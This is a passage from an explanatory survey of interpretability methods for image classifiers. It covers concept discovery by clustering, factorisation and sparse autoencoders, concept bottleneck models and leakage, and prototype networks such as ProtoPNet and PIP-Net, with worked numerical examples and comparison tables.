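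Searching for minimal sets requires an assumption, because 300 concepts have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, far too many to test. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the model away from its original prediction. When they checked this by restoring random concepts to abductive explanations, the prediction stayed the same in 53% to 99% of cases, depending on the group of images. The concepts in an abductive explanation are therefore usually enough to keep the prediction, but this isn't guaranteed. Contrastive explanations are safer, because Canizales and colleagues prove that they don't need the assumption.

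One can also test for a concept without latent directions by changing the picture. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using generative models to produce images with and without a concept and comparing the predictions. If a classifier still outputs "zebra" after the stripes are removed, the stripes weren't necessary for that prediction. The edit must leave the mane, hooves and savannah grass unchanged, and someone has to check this when the image is generated.

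## How are concepts found when nobody has named them?

TCAV and erasure can only test concepts that someone has already thought of. To find others, researchers look for patterns that recur in a model's latent representations and name them later.

This search is a form of compression. The aim is to rebuild thousands of latent vectors from a much shorter list of reusable parts. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, write nearly all the methods below as one problem:

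choose Z and D to minimise ‖A − ZD‖²

Each row of A is a latent vector, each row of D is a part, and Z records how much of each part goes into each vector. The methods differ mainly in the constraints they place on Z and D.

### Clusters of image segments

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) introduced ACE, which cuts photographs of one class into segments, runs each segment separately through a network, and groups segments with similar latent representations. It then discards outliers. For example, nearly every photograph of a police van contains asphalt, so asphalt segments form a cluster, but ACE discards a patch of grass that appears in only one photograph. Finally, ACE ranks the clusters by their TCAV scores. By default, *ConceptExplainer* (2022), a later tool built on ACE, cuts each of 50 photographs into 15, 50 and 80 segments and sorts the resulting 7,250 or so segments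 into 10 concepts.

Viewed as compression, ACE's clustering replaces each segment with the average of its cluster. A segment that shows both asphalt and a tyre therefore has to go into a single cluster. *CRAFT* (2023) objects to this, and also to ACE having to resize each segment and fill the space around it, which can bias the result just as the fill colour did in LIME. Its third objection is that nobody knows how much information ACE loses by discarding outliers.

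### Parts that add up

In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) replaced clustering with factorisation. Their method, ICE, runs whole photographs through the network, so no part of the image has to be filled in. A late convolutional layer produces one latent vector for each location, or patch, of the image. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) then rebuilds each patch's vector as a weighted sum of parts, where the parts and weights can't contain negative numbers.

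Suppose three patches have the latent vectors (2, 0, 2), (0, 3, 0) and (2, 3, 2). Two parts, p = (1, 0, 1) and q = (0, 1, 0), are enough to rebuild them all:

| Patch | Built from | Class score |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 2) | 2p | 6 |
| (0, 3, 0) | 3q | −3 |
| (2, 3, 2) | 2p + 3q | 3 |

The scores come from a linear prediction head with the weights (1, −1, 2). These weights give p a score of 1 + 2 = 3 and q a score of −1. The third patch therefore scores 2 × 3 + 3 × (−1) = 3, which matches the model's own calculation, 2 − 3 + 4 = 3. For a whole image, ICE averages the amount of each part over all patches. If the image consisted of only these three patches, the averages would be 4/3 for p and 2 for q, so p would contribute 4, q would contribute −2, and the image would score 2.

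Zhang and colleagues compared several kinds of factorisation and found that NMF was best at both preserving the model's predictions and producing parts that made sense to people.

However, an exact factorisation may not be unique. If the data contain just the patches (2, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 1), we can rebuild them perfectly from p and q, or by using the two patches themselves as parts. Both versions give the scores 5 and 1, but q counts against the class in the first, while the parts in the second are worth 5 and 1 and so both count in its favour.

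Factorisation also can't separate properties that always occur together. If every patch were a multiple of (2, 3, 2), a single part would rebuild them all. A method given only photographs of red balls may therefore find one part for "red and round". This can happen because most of these methods analyse one class at a time.

*CRAFT* also uses NMF, but on rectangular crops. Many networks are trained on crops, so crops are less likely to distort their output than segments on a plain background. *CRAFT* takes the crops from images that the model assigned to a class, correctly or not, because leaving out the mistakes could hide a bias.

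If a part seems to mix several things, CRAFT splits it into sub-concepts by taking the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorising their representations at an earlier layer. To measure importance, CRAFT varies the amounts of all the parts at random and computes each part's total Sobol index, which is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if all the other parts were held fixed. This index would detect the mane and hooves in the earlier zebra classifier, which erasing one concept at a time missed. CRAFT also draws a saliency map for each part to show where in the image the model responds to it.

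### Concepts with more than one direction

In ICE and CRAFT a concept is a single direction, so it can vary only in strength. But a wheel seen from the side and one seen from the front may produce different latent vectors, and NMF would probably split them into two concepts. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) treats a concept as a subspace, which can contain many directions. MCD first sorts the latent vectors into clusters, each lying close to a line, plane or larger flat subspace. It then finds the main directions within each cluster, and these span the concept.

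MCD puts everything outside these subspaces into a remainder. Each latent vector is the exact sum of its concept components and the remainder, so their contributions to a linear class score also add up exactly. But the remainder has no interpretation, so most of the score can still be unexplained. For example, the concepts might contribute 2 to a score of 10 and the remainder 8. MCD therefore also reports how much of the class's weight vector the concepts cover.

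### Long lists and unstable concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a much longer list of directions, often for all classes at once. Its encoder computes an activation for each direction from a latent vector z, typically max(0, w·z + b), where each direction has its own learned w and b. A common version, TopK, keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this sum as close as possible to z.

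The list of directions is usually longer than the latent vector. Fel and colleagues used 3,840 directions for vectors with 768 entries, five times as many. With that many directions and no limit on how many could be active, perfect reconstruction would be easy and uninformative. SAEs learn from small batches of data, so they can handle far larger datasets than the usual NMF algorithms.

Fel and colleagues compared several methods for learning 2,000 concepts from DINOv2, an image model. They measured reconstruction by R². To measure stability, they trained each method several times, matched the directions from different runs, and averaged the cosine similarity of the matched pairs.

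| Method | Reconstruction (R²) | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Convex NMF | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| TopK SAE | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The TopK SAE reconstructed much better than the two variants of NMF, but it learned substantially different directions on each run. Fel and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, that half the concepts reappear in a second run and half are new. But an average of 0.54 could also mean that every concept returns in a distorted form. Either way, a concept found in one run may not be a lasting feature of the model. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that older dictionary-learning methods often provably recover the same parts.

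The last row shows Fel and colleagues' remedy, the archetypal SAE, in which every direction has to be a mixture of real latent vectors, as in SimplEx. In practice, the mixtures are drawn from 32,000 cluster centres. The relaxed version allows small departures from these mixtures. It found 16,000 concepts in DINOv2, including the shadows of dogs, the edges of petals, and one that covers barbers but not their customers.

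Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute the reason for the stability. Every run of the archetypal SAE starts from the same cluster centres, so two runs have identical directions before training begins. Ordinary SAEs start from different random directions. Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary SAE the same fixed start and measured the distance between runs, where 0 means identical directions:

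| SAE trained on DINOv2 | Distance between runs | Reconstruction (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 |
| Archetypal, fixed start | 0.243 | 0.542 |
| Ordinary, fixed start | 0.068 | 0.570 |

The fixed start alone made the ordinary SAE more stable than the archetypal one. When the researchers gave both kinds random starts on a language model, the ordinary runs converged about twice as fast as the archetypal ones. The image experiment used only photographs of rabbits and one group of settings, so it doesn't show that the archetypal restriction never helps, but it is strong evidence that the original comparison was unfair. If two runs start in the same place and stay close to it, they reveal little about whether the data lead to those concepts.

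Archetypal SAEs may still have other advantages, a possibility Brzozowski and Chung leave open. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and tested whether a single learned concept could indicate each object's presence. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE was right 95% of the time and the TopK SAE 81%. An accuracy of 81% is poor here, because each collage showed only four of the 9 to 20 objects in its dataset, so always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time.

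### What the reconstruction error guarantees

All these methods have an encoder E, which turns a latent vector into amounts of each concept, and most have an obvious decoder, which turns the amounts back into a latent vector. Kůr and colleagues use this common structure to prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on how anyone found the concepts:

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

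All three errors are root-mean-square averages over the same inputs:

- The reconstruction error is the distance between the original and rebuilt latent vectors.
- The fidelity error is the difference between the model's output and the output when its prediction head receives the rebuilt vector.
- The completeness error is, as before, the error of the best possible prediction head for the concept amounts.

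L is the Lipschitz constant of the prediction head, the maximum rate at which its output changes with distance. The first inequality holds because rebuilding the vector and applying the original head is one way to predict from the concept amounts, so the best way can't be worse. The second is the limit that applied to SimplEx's mixtures, averaged over inputs. The proof assumes that the errors are finite and, for the second inequality, that L is finite. L is usually finite for ordinary network heads, although it is hard to calculate exactly when the head has many layers.

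Two new patches, (2, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 2), illustrate the bound with the same parts p and q and the same weights (1, −1, 2). The model scores the patches 1 and 2. Both have the same closest reconstruction, 1.5p + 3q = (1.5, 3, 1.5), which the model scores 1.5.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Completeness error | 0.5 |
| Fidelity error | 0.5 |
| Reconstruction error | √0.5 ≈ 0.71 |
| L, the length of the weight vector | √6 ≈ 2.45 |
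| L × reconstruction error | √3 ≈ 1.73 |

The two patches have the same concept amounts, so any head must give them the same output, and the best output is 1.5. If (1, 3, 2) were not in the data, the completeness error would be zero, because a head could output 1 whenever it received the amounts (1.5, 3). The definition allows any head, including a lookup table, so a low completeness error on a finite dataset can be nearly meaningless.

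Kůr and colleagues compared the fidelity error with its upper bound in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, using five ways of finding concepts. The error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth after the last block of convolutional layers. The bound allows for the worst case, in which the whole reconstruction error lies in the direction that affects the output most, but the actual errors were spread over many directions.

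The guarantee also covers concept contributions. When the decoder and the head are both linear, apart from constants, removing a concept changes the output by the same amount as adding it to an empty representation. The contributions then add up exactly to the output for the reconstructed vector, which may differ from the model's original output. If the original score is 10 and the reconstruction's is 7, the contributions add up to 7.

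None of this makes the parts readable. The engineer's printout of all 2,048 latent entries has a reconstruction error of zero, and so do both factorisations of (2, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 1). The theorem gives no way to tell which of the two a person would recognise.

### Giving the parts names

A part is only a list of numbers, so to interpret it, researchers usually collect the images or patches in which it is strongest and look for what these have in common. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that two people will reach the same interpretation.

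Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, tested this for ACE, MCD and HU-MCD, their revision of MCD. The original MCD divides an image into a grid, so its concepts are blocky regions that ignore the edges of objects. HU-MCD instead cuts out regions with the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects and their parts. It passes the outline through the classifier together with the image and discards activations that come only from the hidden area, so that area doesn't need a fill colour. The rest of the method is the same as in MCD.

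Forty-one people recruited online each saw photographs with one region highlighted, next to five groups of images representing concepts from the same class. They chose the group the region belonged to, said which groups they recognised, and labelled those groups in one or two words. The researchers compared the labels using word vectors, which give related words a high cosine similarity.

| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
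|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the region to the right concept | 70% | 43% | 31% |
| Concepts that people recognised | 67% | 46% | 50% |
| Similarity of labels for the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of labels for different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

With MCD, labels for the same concept were hardly more alike than labels for different ones. People could recognise half its concepts but often couldn't tell them apart. HU-MCD did clearly better on every measure except the last, where it was only slightly ahead of ACE, but people still failed to recognise a third of its concepts. The matching scores may be slightly too high for all three methods, because people could choose up to three groups and the researchers excluded anyone who scored below 20%.

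Much of the improvement probably comes from the Segment Anything Model, which learned from outlines annotated by people. Its regions are easy to name because they follow human boundaries, but the classifier may divide images differently. Grobrügge and colleagues checked whether the regions matter to the classifier by hiding them in order of estimated importance. Accuracy fell faster than with ACE's concepts and at least about as fast as with MCD's, so the more readable concepts didn't seem to be less faithful. One concept for the class "tailed frog" was human hands, which few people would have thought to test for with TCAV. The hands presumably appeared because people were holding the frogs.

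Software can also choose the names. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) gives each SAE direction the word whose CLIP text vector is closest to it. Some word is always the closest, even when the match is poor, so the researchers had people rate concepts with close, middling and distant matches. The raters found these concepts more consistent than the individual entries of CLIP's own representation. Even a close match can be a poor name, though, as with the ship classifier's "sausage" direction.

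*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) starts with the names instead. For each class, a language model proposes 25 concepts, such as "pointy ears" for cats. CLIP then estimates how strongly each concept is present at each location in the training images. The method, LAD, uses these estimates as Z and learns only D, the directions that best rebuild the classifier's latent vectors from the estimates. For a new image, LAD keeps the directions fixed and calculates the amounts from the classifier's latent vectors alone. In the paper's example, "maple neck" marked the guitar's neck in every photograph, while the leading unnamed part from another method marked different regions in different photographs.

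They tested faithfulness on 500 ImageNet classes by adding the most important concepts to an empty representation, or removing them from a full one, and scoring the effect on predictions. Higher is better for both:

| Method | Adding concepts | Removing concepts |
|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE (NMF trained to preserve predictions) | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 |

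Naming the concepts therefore reduces faithfulness little or not at all here. When Akash and colleagues changed the method to learn the amounts as well, which turns it back into ordinary NMF, the score for removing concepts dropped sharply. These tests don't measure whether the names are right, and LAD can use only the concepts that the language model proposes. If "human hands" isn't on the list for frogs, LAD must attribute the effect of the hands to concepts with other names or leave it out.

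## Can a model be built to decide by concepts or by prototypes?

The methods so far explain a finished model, so someone has to check whether the model uses the concepts or examples in the explanation. Building them into the model removes only part of this check. Suppose a classifier scores "stripes", "hooves" and "mane" and then picks a label from those three scores alone. The scores determine the label, but the network that produces them is as opaque as before, and its "stripes" score may not measure stripes.

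### From input to concepts to label

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design that forces every prediction through a list of concepts. One network, g, turns the input into a value for each concept, and a smaller one, f, turns those values into the output. Developers can convert an ordinary network by giving one layer exactly one entry per concept and training each entry to match human labels. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training:

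- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts, while f learns to predict the output from the true concept labels. f receives g's predictions only after training.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- **Joint:** g and f learn together, minimising the error on the output plus λ times the error on the concepts. With λ near zero, this is an ordinary network.

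They tested these models on two tasks. In the first, the models predicted the severity of arthritis, from 0 to 3, in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. In the second, they identified which of 200 bird species appeared in each of 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| Model | Error in X-ray grade (root mean square) | Accuracy on bird species | Accuracy on bird attributes |
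|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 75.7% | 96.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 82.5% | 90.7% (linear probes) |

On X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the standard network. X-ray grading suits this approach because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. On birds, the joint model was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the standard network, and the independent model was 6.5 points less accurate.

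The design also lets people correct the model. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can change that concept's value and get a new prediction. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with their true labels. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models needed several corrections before they improved much, partly because the simulation randomly chose which attributes to correct. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) develops other ways of intervening and reports similar findings for independent and joint models.

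No radiologist took part in the simulation, and the simulated bird expert never made a mistake. A correction changes only the model's estimate of a concept, so if replacing "swollen" with "not swollen" lowers the predicted grade, that doesn't show that reducing the swelling would treat the arthritis.

### Leakage

Suppose a joint model has to tell ravens from crows using the single concept "black". All the birds are black, so the concept can't separate them. But the concept's value can be any number between 0 and 1, and training might produce this arrangement:

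| | Value of "black" | Prediction (raven if above 0.9) | Prediction after a person enters 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | 0.95 | Raven | Raven |
| Crow | 0.85 | Crow | Raven |

The model gets every species right, and both values round to the correct answer, "black". But the difference of 0.1 has nothing to do with colour. It might encode beak size, which the explanation doesn't mention. This is called leakage. High concept accuracy doesn't rule it out, but correcting the concept can reveal it, because replacing the crow's predicted colour value with the true one makes the species prediction wrong.

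Koh and colleagues saw a similar result when they trained a joint X-ray model with a λ of 0.01 instead of 1. Replacing the model's predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased its error. Leakage would produce this, but so would badly learned concepts.

On birds, corrections did not improve the joint model, the most accurate of the three bottlenecks. The researchers suspect this was partly because of how they entered the corrections. The bird model's f received raw scores instead of probabilities, so they had to choose a score to stand for "present" and used the 95th percentile of the training scores. A joint model that passed probabilities to f responded better to corrections, but its accuracy before any corrections was 77.6% instead of 80.1%.

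With independent training, f can't learn a hidden code because it is trained only on the true labels. Another check is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 and see how far accuracy falls. In the example, it would fall from 100% to 50%, assuming equal numbers of ravens and crows. A fall doesn't prove leakage, though, since rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty about whether a concept is present.

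Even without leakage, g may detect a concept from the wrong features of the input. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied post-hoc explanation methods to bottleneck models and found that their concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. The post-hoc methods may be partly at fault, since they can be unreliable. But the bird data make the finding plausible because, as the paper notes, all training photographs of a species have the same attribute labels. A network that recognises a crow by its beak can therefore predict "black wings" without using the wing pixels. The X-rays don't have this problem, because their concept labels differ from image to image.

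Koh and colleagues found that a bottleneck can reduce a model's reliance on irrelevant cues. They pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misclassified 63% of the birds, while the bottleneck models did better but still misclassified 48% to 50%. Species with different backgrounds share attributes, so the background predicts wing colour less well than it predicts species.

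### Giving the concepts more room

Leakage helps a model most when the list of concepts leaves out something useful. In 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed making room for this extra information with concept embeddings, which represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. The model computes a concept's score from its vector, but the prediction head receives the vector itself. Kůr and colleagues point out that the vector can retain predictive information beyond the score. The vector for "black" could then encode beak size without distorting the score for blackness. But the reader sees only the score, so the explanation still omits beak size.

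A side channel directly from the input to the output could also supply information missing from the list of concepts. Koh and colleagues warn that it may carry information about the listed concepts as well, in which case correcting a concept would no longer remove the whole effect of the mistake.

Label-free CBM and LaBo, both from 2023, instead get a longer list by asking a language model to propose concepts. This avoids labelling images, and a more complete list should reduce the need for leakage. But without labels, nobody has confirmed that the score for "black wings" measures black wings. The scores come from a model such as CLIP, which can attach the wrong word to a direction, as the ship classifier's "sausage" showed.

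### "This looks like that"

Prototype networks build similar examples into the model. The best known is ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019 in a paper called *This Looks Like That*. It compares parts of a new image with parts of training images and bases its prediction on the similarities. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, describe the calculation:

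1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of latent vectors, such as 7 by 7, with one vector for each patch.
2. For every prototype, which is a vector of the same length, the network measures the distance d to each patch. The similarity is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant.
3. The network keeps only the highest similarity for each prototype.
4. A linear layer multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each class.

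With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match has a similarity of 9.2, and a patch at distance 1 has 0.69.

Training first pulls patches towards prototypes of their own class and pushes them away from those of other classes. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of its class, so that the prototype can be shown as part of a real image. Finally, it adjusts the weights of the linear layer.

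The similarities determine the prediction, just as the concept values do in a bottleneck model. But they measure distance in latent space, while a viewer judges similarity by eye. According to Schlinge and colleagues, Hoffmann and colleagues found in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that ProtoPNet struggles with compression artefacts and with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to mislead a network. People barely notice such changes, so two patches can look the same to a person but have quite different similarities to a prototype. Patches that look different can also have the same similarity.

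Even the location of a patch is uncertain. ProtoPNet enlarges the 7-by-7 map of similarities to the size of the image and highlights the strongest region. This assumes that each latent vector depends only on the corresponding part of the image, but in a deep network it usually depends on a much larger area.

Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with two successors. ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes. PIP-Net treats each entry of a patch's latent vector as a prototype and makes the similarities for a patch add up to 1. It also trains on two altered versions of each patch and rewards the network for matching both to the same prototype. On the bird photographs, the results were:

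| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes in the model | Prototypes active per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 |

A prototype counts as active if its similarity is more than a tenth of the highest similarity in the image. PIP-Net was also the least affected by small changes in colour, noise and compression, as expected from how it is trained. ProtoPNet's prototypes for a class tended to respond to the same places, and the researchers infer that they captured general shape and colour instead of separate parts of the bird.

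Some prototypes show background, and ProtoPNet's designers recommend removing them. Removing them reduced accuracy from 70.2% to 69.1%, which Schlinge and colleagues take as evidence that the background matters to the predictions. This evidence is weak because the drop is smaller than the variation between training runs.

### How many prototypes does it take to guarantee a prediction?

ProtoPNet's explanation shows only the few prototypes with the highest similarities. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, ask whether these are enough to imply the prediction. They use an imaginary network with five prototypes that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins:

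| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor scores 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 and the royal 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the network predicts "royal". An explanation that shows only the top prototype would show the royal's beak, with a similarity of 8. If another picture has similarities of 6 for the emperor's beak and 7 for its neck patch, and the other similarities are unchanged, the emperor scores 137 and the network predicts "emperor". The explanation would still show the royal's beak with a similarity of 8.

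Showing the top two prototypes solves the problem. If the neck patch ranks second with a similarity of 3, the other three similarities must lie between 0 and 3. The worst case for "royal" is 3 for the emperor's beak, 3 for the black back and 0 for the crests. The emperor then scores 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 and the royal 15 + 80 + 0 = 95. The network therefore classifies every picture with these top two similarities as a royal penguin. This guarantee holds for every value that the omitted similarities could take, whereas the abductive explanations in concept erasure fill in one neutral value for whatever they leave out.

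Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets with ten prototypes per class and added prototypes in order of similarity until the prediction was certain. This took an average of 9 prototypes for handwritten digits, 25 for cars, 78 for pets and 239 for birds. They conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations, which show about ten prototypes, are misleading.

The averages don't support "nearly all". Correctly classified cars needed only 12 on average, so ten may have been enough for many of them. The top ten usually don't guarantee the prediction, but the calculation also allows combinations of similarities that no photograph could produce, so there may be no real picture with the same top ten and a different label.

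Incorrect predictions needed far more prototypes, 141 on average for cars. A high number could therefore be a sign that a prediction is unreliable.

The researchers also tried to shorten the explanations by using geometry. If a patch is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from another, then the patch must be between 4 and 6 from the second prototype. One known distance can therefore limit many unknown ones. For correct predictions on CIFAR-10, explanations needed fewer than seven pairs of a patch and a prototype on average. For misclassified birds, the explanation had to include all 98,000 pairs, which is no easier to read than an entire latent representation.

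*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to other prototype networks. On bird images, guaranteeing a prediction needed an average of 314 prototypes for a newly trained ProtoPNet, 67 for ProtoPool and 18 for PIP-Net. PIP-Net's weights are never negative and are mostly zero, and its similarities can't exceed 1, so the prototypes left out can't change the prediction as much. A reader can just about manage 18 pictures, but on a dataset of flowers even the most compact explanations for PIP-Net contained 103 prototypes on average.

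These guarantees concern only the similarities, and a real network provides image patches without the names that make the penguin example readable.

### Tracing concepts through the whole model

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) builds a model around concepts that nobody specified in advance. It inserts a sparse autoencoder into a trained image classifier and passes only the autoencoder's reconstruction to the later layers. The model's own prediction is therefore the one made from the reconstruction, whereas with a post-hoc autoencoder the two can differ.

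The classifier is a B-cos network, whose layers have no constant terms. Each unit multiplies its weighted sum by a power of the cosine between its weights and its input. If a unit has weights (1, 0), an input of (3, 4) and a power of 1, the weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. A weighted sum with weights (0.6, 0) gives the same output for that input. Every layer can be rewritten this way for a given input. Each class score is therefore exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's activation is a sum of contributions from pixels. In one photograph of a school bus, a concept for yellow provided 4.3% of the class score.

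An exact sum doesn't show what would happen without a concept, because the new weights depend on the input. In the example, the second entry contributes 0 × 4 = 0, but removing it changes the input to (3, 0), which raises the cosine to 1 and the output from 1.8 to 3. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore tested the contributions by deleting concepts, starting with the largest contributors. Class scores and accuracy fell faster than when they ranked concepts by saliency or by the Sobol indices that CRAFT uses. At one of the earlier layers, deleting a few concepts made accuracy collapse. These concepts contributed to every decision, so a reader learns little about any particular image from their presence.

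Because the classes share concepts, FaCT can help explain why the model predicted one class rather than another. When the model misclassified basketball as volleyball, concepts that seemed to represent balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both scores, while other concepts contributed to only one.

The researchers propose the C²-score to measure whether a concept responds to the same kind of thing in different images. For each image, they average the features of another network, DINOv2, giving more weight to the pixels that contributed most to the concept. They compute the average cosine similarity between these averages for different images and subtract the value for a random concept. The subtraction matters because photographs of the same class resemble each other anyway. For a random concept, the average similarity was about 0.0005 across all images but 0.40 within a single class.

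FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the individual channels of the original B-cos network. In a user study, the score correlated positively with the interpretability ratings of each of the 38 volunteers, and strongly for 20 of them. But the score depends on DINOv2's measure of similarity, so a concept that people recognise could score low if DINOv2 doesn't represent its examples as similar.

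### The cost in accuracy

On ImageNet, FaCT lost less than 3% accuracy compared with the same B-cos networks without autoencoders. This is a fair measure of the accuracy lost by adding the concept layer, but it excludes any loss from using a B-cos network instead of a standard one.

It is less clear how much accuracy a model loses by using prototypes. The five kinds of prototype network that Soria and colleagues trained in 2026 identified between 81.4% and 86.8% of the birds correctly, but the researchers trained no ordinary network for comparison. Neither did Schlinge and colleagues, who consider it an unsolved problem to make truly interpretable models as accurate as black boxes. Their ProtoPNet reached 70.2% on the bird dataset, while Soria and colleagues' ProtoPNet reached 83.9%. Schlinge and colleagues had warned that their training was not optimal, and the gap of almost 14 points is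 much larger than the losses that Koh and colleagues measured for concept bottlenecks. A prototype network's accuracy is therefore little evidence of how much accuracy prototypes lose unless someone also trains an ordinary network on the same data in the same way.

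## What does each kind of explanation leave out, and can the two be joined?

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into seabirds and landbirds. Nearly all the seabirds in its training data were over water, and it has learned to rely on the water. It correctly labels a new photograph of a gull over the sea, and someone asks why.

An explanation by similar cases shows three other seabirds, all over water. The water is the cue, but every picture also has white plumage, spread wings and a flat horizon, and the explanation doesn't show which of these matters. It would be more helpful if the classifier made a mistake, such as calling a woodpecker on a branch above a lake a seabird. If the neighbours were again gulls over the sea, the reader could rule out plumage and wings, because the woodpecker doesn't share them. The reader would still have to think of the water, and then test that idea with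 a photograph such as one of a gull in a car park.

A concept score can single out the water only if "water" is on the list of concepts, and an ornithologist choosing them would more likely suggest beaks, plumage and webbed feet. Those scores could be worse than none. Most pictures of webbed feet also show water, so the direction for "webbed feet" may partly point towards water and get a high score, which would make the classifier look sensible. A method that discovers concepts might find a part that responds to patches of waves, but its usefulness depends on how people label it. Someone who labels it "blue" will expect the classifier to make mistakes with clear skies, not ponds.

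Similar examples can explain a prediction without a vocabulary of concepts, but the reader has to infer which shared feature mattered to the model. If all the neighbours are gulls over the sea, adding more of them won't show whether the model relied on the bird or the water. A concept explanation names the feature, but only if it is in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary includes beaks but not water, more exact scores for beaks won't show that the model relied on water.

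Chess programs give some idea of how much of a model human concepts can describe. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts could be predicted from the internal representations of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without seeing any human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another network, which plays at grandmaster level, and detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may use ideas that players have no words for, or they may encode the familiar ones in a form that is harder to detect.

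### How separate are they?

In practice the two kinds of explanation overlap. TCAV defines "striped" by a set of striped pictures, and a discovered concept is shown as a row of image crops and put into words only afterwards.

Psychologists have long disagreed about a similar question, how people decide which category something belongs to. In the classical theory, a category is defined by conditions that all its members, and nothing else, meet. Prototype theory, which Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s, holds that people compare a new thing with a summary of what is typical of the category, which would explain why a robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does. Exemplar theories hold that people compare it with particular instances they remember.

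The methods for named concepts differ in much the same way. A concept activation vector summarises all the striped examples in one direction. A concept activation region keeps many of them and measures closeness to each, which is how it could group the tiger with the zebra. This similarity in calculation doesn't show which explanations are faithful or which ones people understand.

### Comparing a case with typical cases, concept by concept

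The two kinds of explanation leave out different things, so several researchers have tried to combine them. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) introduced prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), which compare a prediction with typical predictions of the same class and list the concepts on which they differ.

PCX treats each entry of a latent representation as a concept. To measure how much each entry contributed to a class score, it uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network and divides it among the entries of each layer. Every training image of a class thus becomes a vector of relevances, ν. PCX then describes the class as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters:

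p(ν) = λ₁N(ν; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + λₘN(ν; μₘ, Σₘ)

Each cluster has a share λ, a centre μ and a spread Σ. The centres are the prototypes, and PCX shows each one as the training image nearest to it. A low p(ν) marks a new prediction as unusual. The difference ν − μ shows why. Its entries are positive for concepts the model used more than usual and negative for concepts it used less. In one example, a flamingo prediction relied more on water and less on red than usual.

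This seems ideal for the bird classifier, but the comparison can hide the fault. Suppose the seabird class has a single prototype and only two concepts matter:

| Photograph | Relevance of wings | Relevance of water | Difference from prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabird prototype | 2.0 | 5.0 | |
| Gull over the sea | 2.2 | 4.9 | +0.2, −0.1 |
| Woodpecker over a lake | 0.3 | 5.1 | −1.7, +0.1 |
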